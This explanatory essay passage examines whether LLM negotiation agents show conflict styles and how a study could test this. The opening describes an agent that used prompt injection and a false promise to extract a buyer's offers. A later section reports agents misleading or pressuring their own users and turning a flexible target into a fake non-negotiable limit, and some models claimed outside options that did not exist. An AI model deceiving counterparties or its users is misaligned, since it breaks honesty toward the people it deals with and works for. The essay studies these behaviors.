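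"Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, putting text in a message that another model will treat as an instruction. It asked the other agent to list its first, second and final offers, and falsely promised not to see the answers. In one negotiation, the buyer listed $100, $110 and $120, and "Inject+Voss" accepted $120. It ranked second for value claimed but near the bottom for the impression it made.

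Its aims were competitive, but nobody would have predicted this method from the words "competing style". The buyer's response is also hard to classify. The buyer gave up its entire bargaining position, which could look like accommodating or like the open sharing of information that collaborating requires. More likely, it followed an instruction it should have ignored.

### Would newer models respond in the same way?

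The competition provides no evidence on this, because every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues chose it partly because it followed prompts faithfully and was cheap enough for a large tournament.

The published transcripts contain mistakes that a stronger model would be less likely to make. In one, a seller called "Mr. Nice Guy" asked for $100. The buyer replied that a similar chair cost $120 at the store and asked for a price closer to that, which would have meant paying more. The seller then lowered its price to $90. The buyer who paid "Therapist 2.0" $126 would have done better at the store, unless the cushion was worth at least $6.

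If newer agents keep better track of their outside options, a pleasant manner may persuade fewer of them to accept bad terms, and a rude one may drive fewer of them away from good terms. The advantage of warmth would then shrink. But newer models may follow detailed style instructions more consistently, which could widen the differences between warm and cold agents. Running the same prompts on a current model would help show which effect is stronger.

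### Following a style and having one

When an agent told to compete refuses to settle, this shows that the model can match its behavior to a description of competing, but not that it competes without being told to. In AgentMediation, models followed instructions for all five styles. If following an instruction were enough to have a style, the same model would have five incompatible styles at once.

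An agent that acts out a style may not know what the style category means. If the prompt defines avoiding as withdrawing from conflict, an agent that withdraws may only be following the definition. Its behavior is better evidence of knowledge when the right action depends on the situation, as on the last turn of the game in which prosocial models became more likely to stop.

Psychologists also give people instructions. In many experiments on the dual-concern model, researchers told negotiators to cooperate or to look after themselves, then tested whether the change in concern changed their behavior. The results taught researchers something about negotiation, but they didn't show that the participants were cooperative people. Experiments with instructed agents can test the same theory, and they have the same limit.

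Saponara and colleagues draw a similar distinction, concluding that a model can be useful for simulating people with different social preferences even if its own are as unstable as their tests suggested.

Behavior that persists despite an instruction may be better evidence of a model's own tendencies. Many models in that study kept their usual way of playing after receiving a human orientation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals depended on whom the aggressive strategy would harm. These behaviors could reflect a lasting disposition, but they could also come from a poor understanding of the game or from safety training that applies only to certain topics.

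The company that buys office chairs may only need an agent that reliably follows a style. If the word "collaborative" in the prompt makes the agent ask about delivery dates and propose trades, the company can use that word to control the agent. But the agent's behavior then reflects both the prompt and the model. To learn how the model bargains without an assigned style, the company would have to remove the word and see what the agent offers.

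## How can the match between stated and actual style be tested?

Removing the word "collaborative" from the prompt would show how one agent bargains, but not whether a questionnaire could have predicted it. To test that, researchers would have to compare many models' questionnaire scores with how those models bargain. Earlier experiments supply most of what such a study would need.

### Fixing the agent and asking the questions

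An agent is a model plus a prompt, so the researchers should fix both before testing. Suppose they choose 50 models and give each the same purchasing prompt. The prompt states the agent's role, the points each deal is worth and the outside option, and contains no style words such as "firm" or "friendly". They also keep each model's version and settings the same throughout.

Each agent should play the seller as well as the buyer. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compared people with four OpenAI models, found that GPT-4o-mini's bargaining consistently favored the buyer. Such a model could appear to have a competing style when it buys and an accommodating style when it sells.

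The agent then takes the TKI and the ROCI-II with the purchasing prompt in place. Because models may favor an option for its position or its flattering tone, the researchers present every TKI pair in both orders, reverse the ROCI-II's scale half the time and write several versions of each item. Rewording the items matters more than repeating them. The models in Contreras's study got almost identical scores from run to run, with correlations of at least 0.965. But the questionnaire measured the same tendencies with both statements to rate and short scenarios with four possible responses, and these two formats ranked the models in unrelated ways (an average correlation of −0.07).

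The five TKI scores can be turned into a score for each axis:

assertiveness = competing + collaborating − avoiding − accommodating

cooperativeness = collaborating + accommodating − competing − avoiding

A respondent who scores 2 on competing, 10 on collaborating, 9 on compromising, 3 on avoiding and 6 on accommodating gets 3 for assertiveness and 11 for cooperativeness. These two axis scores have an advantage over the five style scores because they don't correlate when respondents flip a coin on every item, whereas any two style scores correlate at −0.25. If a study finds a link between the axes, the TKI's fixed total is therefore not enough to explain it.

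The negotiations take place in new conversations, since questionnaire answers that stay in view can act like an instruction.

### Opponents with known rules

When two language models negotiate, the result depends on both of them. An agent that pays too much may have given in easily, or it may have met an unusually stubborn seller. Researchers can separate these explanations by having every agent negotiate against the same set of programs, whose rules the researchers know but the agents don't.

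TERMS-Bench, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, introduced, works this way. At the start of each price negotiation, the opponent gets a hidden limit, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). It never accepts an offer beyond its limit. It is more likely to accept an offer that is good for it, and more likely to accept when it is in a hurry. If it makes a counteroffer, it moves part of the way toward its limit:

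new price = old price − λ × (old price − limit) + a small random amount

A seller that last asked for $100, has a limit of $70 and a λ of 0.2 will next ask for about $94. The value of λ depends on urgency, stance and how much the agent has recently conceded. The program chooses its move before a language model, GPT-5.2, writes the message that goes with it, so the wording can't change the price.

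Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models the same 1,800 negotiations. Where a deal was possible, 12 of the models reached one at least 95 percent of the time. These 12 differed more in how much of the gap between the two sides' limits they took, with averages ranging from 52 to 69 percent. The other model, GPT-4o-mini, reached a deal only 52 percent of the time and took 19 percent of the gap, less than a simple program that barely moved from its opening price.

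Zhang and colleagues also sorted the models into five types by how they haggled. Some, for example, opened with an ambitious price and held it, while others opened ambitiously but then conceded. No model changed type when it faced a different kind of opponent, and behavior varied much more between models than it did for a single model across opponents. This is good evidence that a model can have a stable behavioral style without being told to adopt one.

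But these five types are not the five conflict styles. Price was the only issue, so the results could not distinguish collaborating from compromising. Assertiveness may not be a single trait either. GLM-5.1 held out for good prices when a deal was possible, but sometimes broke its own limit when no deal could suit both sides. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro did the opposite, conceding quickly when a deal was possible and keeping to its limit when one was not.

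TERMS-Bench can also separate the effect of an opponent's words from that of its offers, which the MIT competition could not do. Some opponents followed the same pricing rules but sent different messages, which either hinted at the opponent's true stance or revealed nothing about it. All 13 models got worse deals when the hints were present, even though the hints should have helped. They lost between 1 and 6 percent of the gap, and the loss was statistically significant for nine of them. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their strategy. A study of conflict styles should therefore use the same pricing rules with warm, neutral and hostile messages.

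The opponents must also include a very stubborn one. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine versions of language models and several simpler programs divide items that each side valued differently. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best balance of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. A study with only flexible opponents could have missed this difference.

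### The same agent with and without its user

Most bargaining experiments tell the agent what its user wants and then let it negotiate alone. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether this affects the agent's behavior. The study ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including sales, a split of $100 and trades over several kinds of item. In some runs, one agent could consult its user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, through a private channel and needed the user's consent to close a deal.

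Agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average than agents without one. They opened more ambitiously, made smaller concessions and made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent for agents without a user. One user called a figure a strong target rather than a minimum and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

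This looks like a shift toward competing on the five-style grid, but the effect varied by game. Payouts rose by 36 percent in a simple sale and by 26 percent in the split of $100. They didn't change significantly in the two games where the players divided several kinds of item. In one of these games the agents' opening offers were less ambitious than before, and in the other their concessions were larger. Among the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 19 percent more with a user, while Claude Sonnet 5's 1.7 percent gain could be due to chance.

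The extra earnings disappeared when the user answered every question with a remark such as "I'll leave it to you", so they came from what the user said. Some of the toughness may therefore reflect the user's instructions. Misconduct was less common with a passive user but did not disappear. With an active user, 14.3 percent of agents misled or pressured that user at least once, compared with 8.6 percent when the user was passive. Misconduct did not correlate with the agents' earnings.

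If models react differently to a user, the toughest model without a user may not be the toughest with one. If the two rankings differ, a single TKI score per model can't match both.

Tests also need to vary the negotiators' outside options, because a change in leverage should change what a sensible negotiator accepts. In six scenarios where one side had more power, the models in *LLM Rationalis?* opened near the edge of the range of possible deals regardless of their leverage, while people adjusted. Because such a model opens ambitiously out of fixed habit, its opening is little evidence of how it judged the situation.

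A full study could combine these conditions.

| What the researchers change | Versions |
|---|---|
| Role | buyer, seller |
| Payoffs | one price, several issues |
| Outside option | poor, good |
| Opponent's offers | rigid, steadily conceding, returning concessions |
| Opponent's wording | warm, neutral, hostile |
| User | absent, passive, active |

This makes 216 combinations. Running each five times with 50 models would take 54,000 negotiations, fewer than a third of the number in the MIT competition. Every agent should get the same payoffs in each combination. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) did this by giving identical random endowments to 216 people, language models and programs in a trading game, so differences in results came from the players, not their endowments.

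### Scoring offers, words and skill

An agent's choice of deal shows only the ratio of its two concerns, so the researchers need a separate behavioral measure of each. For assertiveness, they could count how often an agent turns down a deal that beats its outside option in order to ask for more. For cooperativeness, they could tell the agent what each deal is worth to the seller, then count how often it proposes a change that helps the seller without making the deal worse for itself. An agent can score high on both measures or low on both.

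Human readers, or an LLM judge from another company, should score the wording separately from the offers, with prices and terms hidden. A judge who sees that the agent never moved from $81 may call its polite messages assertive, and the transcript scores would then agree with the offers because the judge had seen them. The prompt is a better source than the messages for facts such as the outside option, because some models in *LLM Rationalis?* claimed outside options that didn't exist, o4-mini most often.

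A model that rarely proposes trades may be unable to find them. To check this, the researchers would show each agent both sides' payoffs and tell it to propose the deal with the largest combined payoff. An agent that fails this test should not get a low cooperativeness score for missing the same trades in ordinary negotiations.

Asking the agent what the other side wants isn't a sufficient test. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents given information about the other side's preferences described them accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. TERMS-Bench found a similar problem in the weakest model it tested, GPT-4o-mini. Telling the model the opponent's hidden limit, urgency and stance closed only 2 percent of the gap between its results and those of a near-optimal program, while the same information closed the whole gap for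 Claude Opus 4.7.

Differences in skill could also create misleading correlations across models. In more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that more capable models created more joint value and took more from weaker opponents. If researchers read the first result as cooperativeness and the second as assertiveness, the two traits would seem correlated, although both results came from skill. Researchers should therefore measure skill separately and check whether any link between questionnaire scores and offers remains among equally skilled models.

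### Two axes, three ways of measuring them

Each model now has six scores: assertiveness and cooperativeness, each measured from questionnaires, transcripts and offers. A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of the correlations between these scores. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed it in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* because every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Two traits can therefore appear related just because the same questionnaire measured both.

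The figures below are invented to illustrate a good result. A stands for assertiveness and C for cooperativeness. Correlations between two measures of the same trait are in bold.

| | A, questionnaire | C, questionnaire | A, transcript | C, transcript | A, offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, questionnaire | 0.20 | | | | |
| A, transcript | **0.42** | 0.08 | | | |
| C, transcript | 0.05 | **0.40** | 0.25 | | |
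| A, offers | **0.39** | 0.04 | **0.48** | 0.10 | |
| C, offers | 0.06 | **0.36** | 0.09 | **0.45** | 0.15 |

The bold correlations must be clearly above zero, because different ways of measuring assertiveness should rank the models similarly. They must also be higher than correlations between different traits measured in different ways, such as the 0.04 between questionnaire cooperativeness and assertive offers. If high cooperativeness scores predicted assertive offers as well as high assertiveness scores did, the questionnaire would not be distinguishing the two traits.

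A harder requirement is that the bold correlations exceed those between different traits measured in the same way, which here are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15. Suppose some models inflate their self-ratings on both traits. The 0.20 might then rise to 0.65 while the 0.39 fell to 0.10, and the questionnaire would mostly measure self-praise. Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to be related in a similar way under every method. With only two traits, this means that 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15 should be reasonably close.

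Real data often fail these tests. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The classmates may have formed one overall impression of each child. In another study, military officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership on 11 traits. Only one trait passed the easier comparison with different traits measured in different ways, and none passed the harder one.

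The methods also need to be very different. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used this matrix to compare two personality questionnaires, and some models passed. This shows that the questionnaires agree, but a model could answer both consistently and still behave differently from its answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted the approach to 56 benchmarks, checking whether those meant to measure the same ability ranked models more similarly than those meant to measure different abilities. For conflict styles, the correlations between questionnaires and offers are the most informative, because these two methods have the least in common.

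### Noise in the scores

Imperfect measures make a real relationship look weaker. The expected correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between a model's stated and actual assertiveness is 0.60. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.60 and the offer score 0.70, the researchers should expect to observe

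0.60 × √(0.60 × 0.70) = 0.60 × 0.648 ≈ 0.39

This is the 0.39 in the invented matrix. A reader who took it at face value would underestimate the link by about a third.

Researchers can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed correlation by 0.648, but they have to choose the right measure of reliability. Contreras's scores had a reliability near 1 across repeated runs and near 0 between the two kinds of item. Agreement between reworded items, and between different negotiations, is a better measure than agreement between repetitions of the same item or negotiation.

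Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, deal with measurement error more thoroughly by estimating all the correlations in the matrix without it. They then test whether the differences between the correlations could be due to chance, which Campbell and Fiske's original rules do not do. However, they demonstrate the method on data from 18,047 students, and a few dozen models would probably be too few for it.

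### A thousand runs are not a thousand models

Suppose a study of 20 models finds a correlation of 0.40 between questionnaire scores and offers. To calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, statisticians first convert the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40)) ≈ 0.424

The standard error on this scale is 1 ÷ √(20 − 3), or about 0.243. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from −0.052 to 0.899, which converts back to correlations from about −0.05 to 0.72. The result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one.

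Running each of the 20 models 50 times would produce 1,000 pairs of scores, but the sample size in the formula should still be 20, because the 50 runs of one model all come from the same system. If that model happens to combine a cooperative self-description with cooperative offers, every run will repeat the coincidence. Using 1,000 would wrongly shrink the interval to between 0.35 and 0.45. Extra runs make each model's average more precise, but they provide no information about untested models.

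Contreras counted each of the 25 models, rather than each run, as one observation. The effective sample may be smaller than 25, since models from one company often share training data and methods. Contreras therefore repeated the analysis, leaving out each developer's models in turn, and the conclusions held. An 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.39 would require about 50 unrelated models. Showing that one correlation in the matrix is higher than another would require still more.

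To study a single model, researchers can instead check whether its answers and behavior change together across many prompts, as Kocielnik and colleagues did for sycophancy and risk-taking. The prompts are then the sample, and the result applies only to that model.

### Deciding in advance what would count

With so many scores and conditions, researchers could probably find some pattern that favored the five styles. They should publish their criteria before collecting data, as Contreras did.

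| Conclusion | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| The five categories hold | Each style's questionnaire score predicts matching offers better than the other four scores do, and the five scores together predict new negotiations better than the two axis scores |
| Only the two axes hold | The matrix passes Campbell and Fiske's tests, but the five style scores predict no better than the axis scores |
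| Neither holds | Correlations between matching scores are close to zero, no higher than those between mismatched scores, or present in only one setting |

Compromising and avoiding are the most useful styles for distinguishing the first two conclusions. If compromising is a style of its own, agents that score high on it should keep splitting issues evenly even after they have seen a trade that is better for both sides. If they switch to the trade, they were splitting issues only because they hadn't found it. Agents that score high on avoiding should stall or leave even when a profitable deal is available, not just when their outside option is better.

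A correlation near zero supports the last conclusion only if its confidence interval is narrow. With 50 models and an observed correlation of 0, the interval would run from −0.28 to 0.28, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one. With 20 models, the researchers should call the result undecided.

Assertiveness and cooperativeness could still be useful descriptions of how agents bargain even if the agents' questionnaire answers predicted neither. This would be the case if scores from offers agreed with scores from transcripts and both stayed stable when the opponent and payoffs changed. The chair company could then place its agent on the grid by watching it negotiate, without giving it the TKI.
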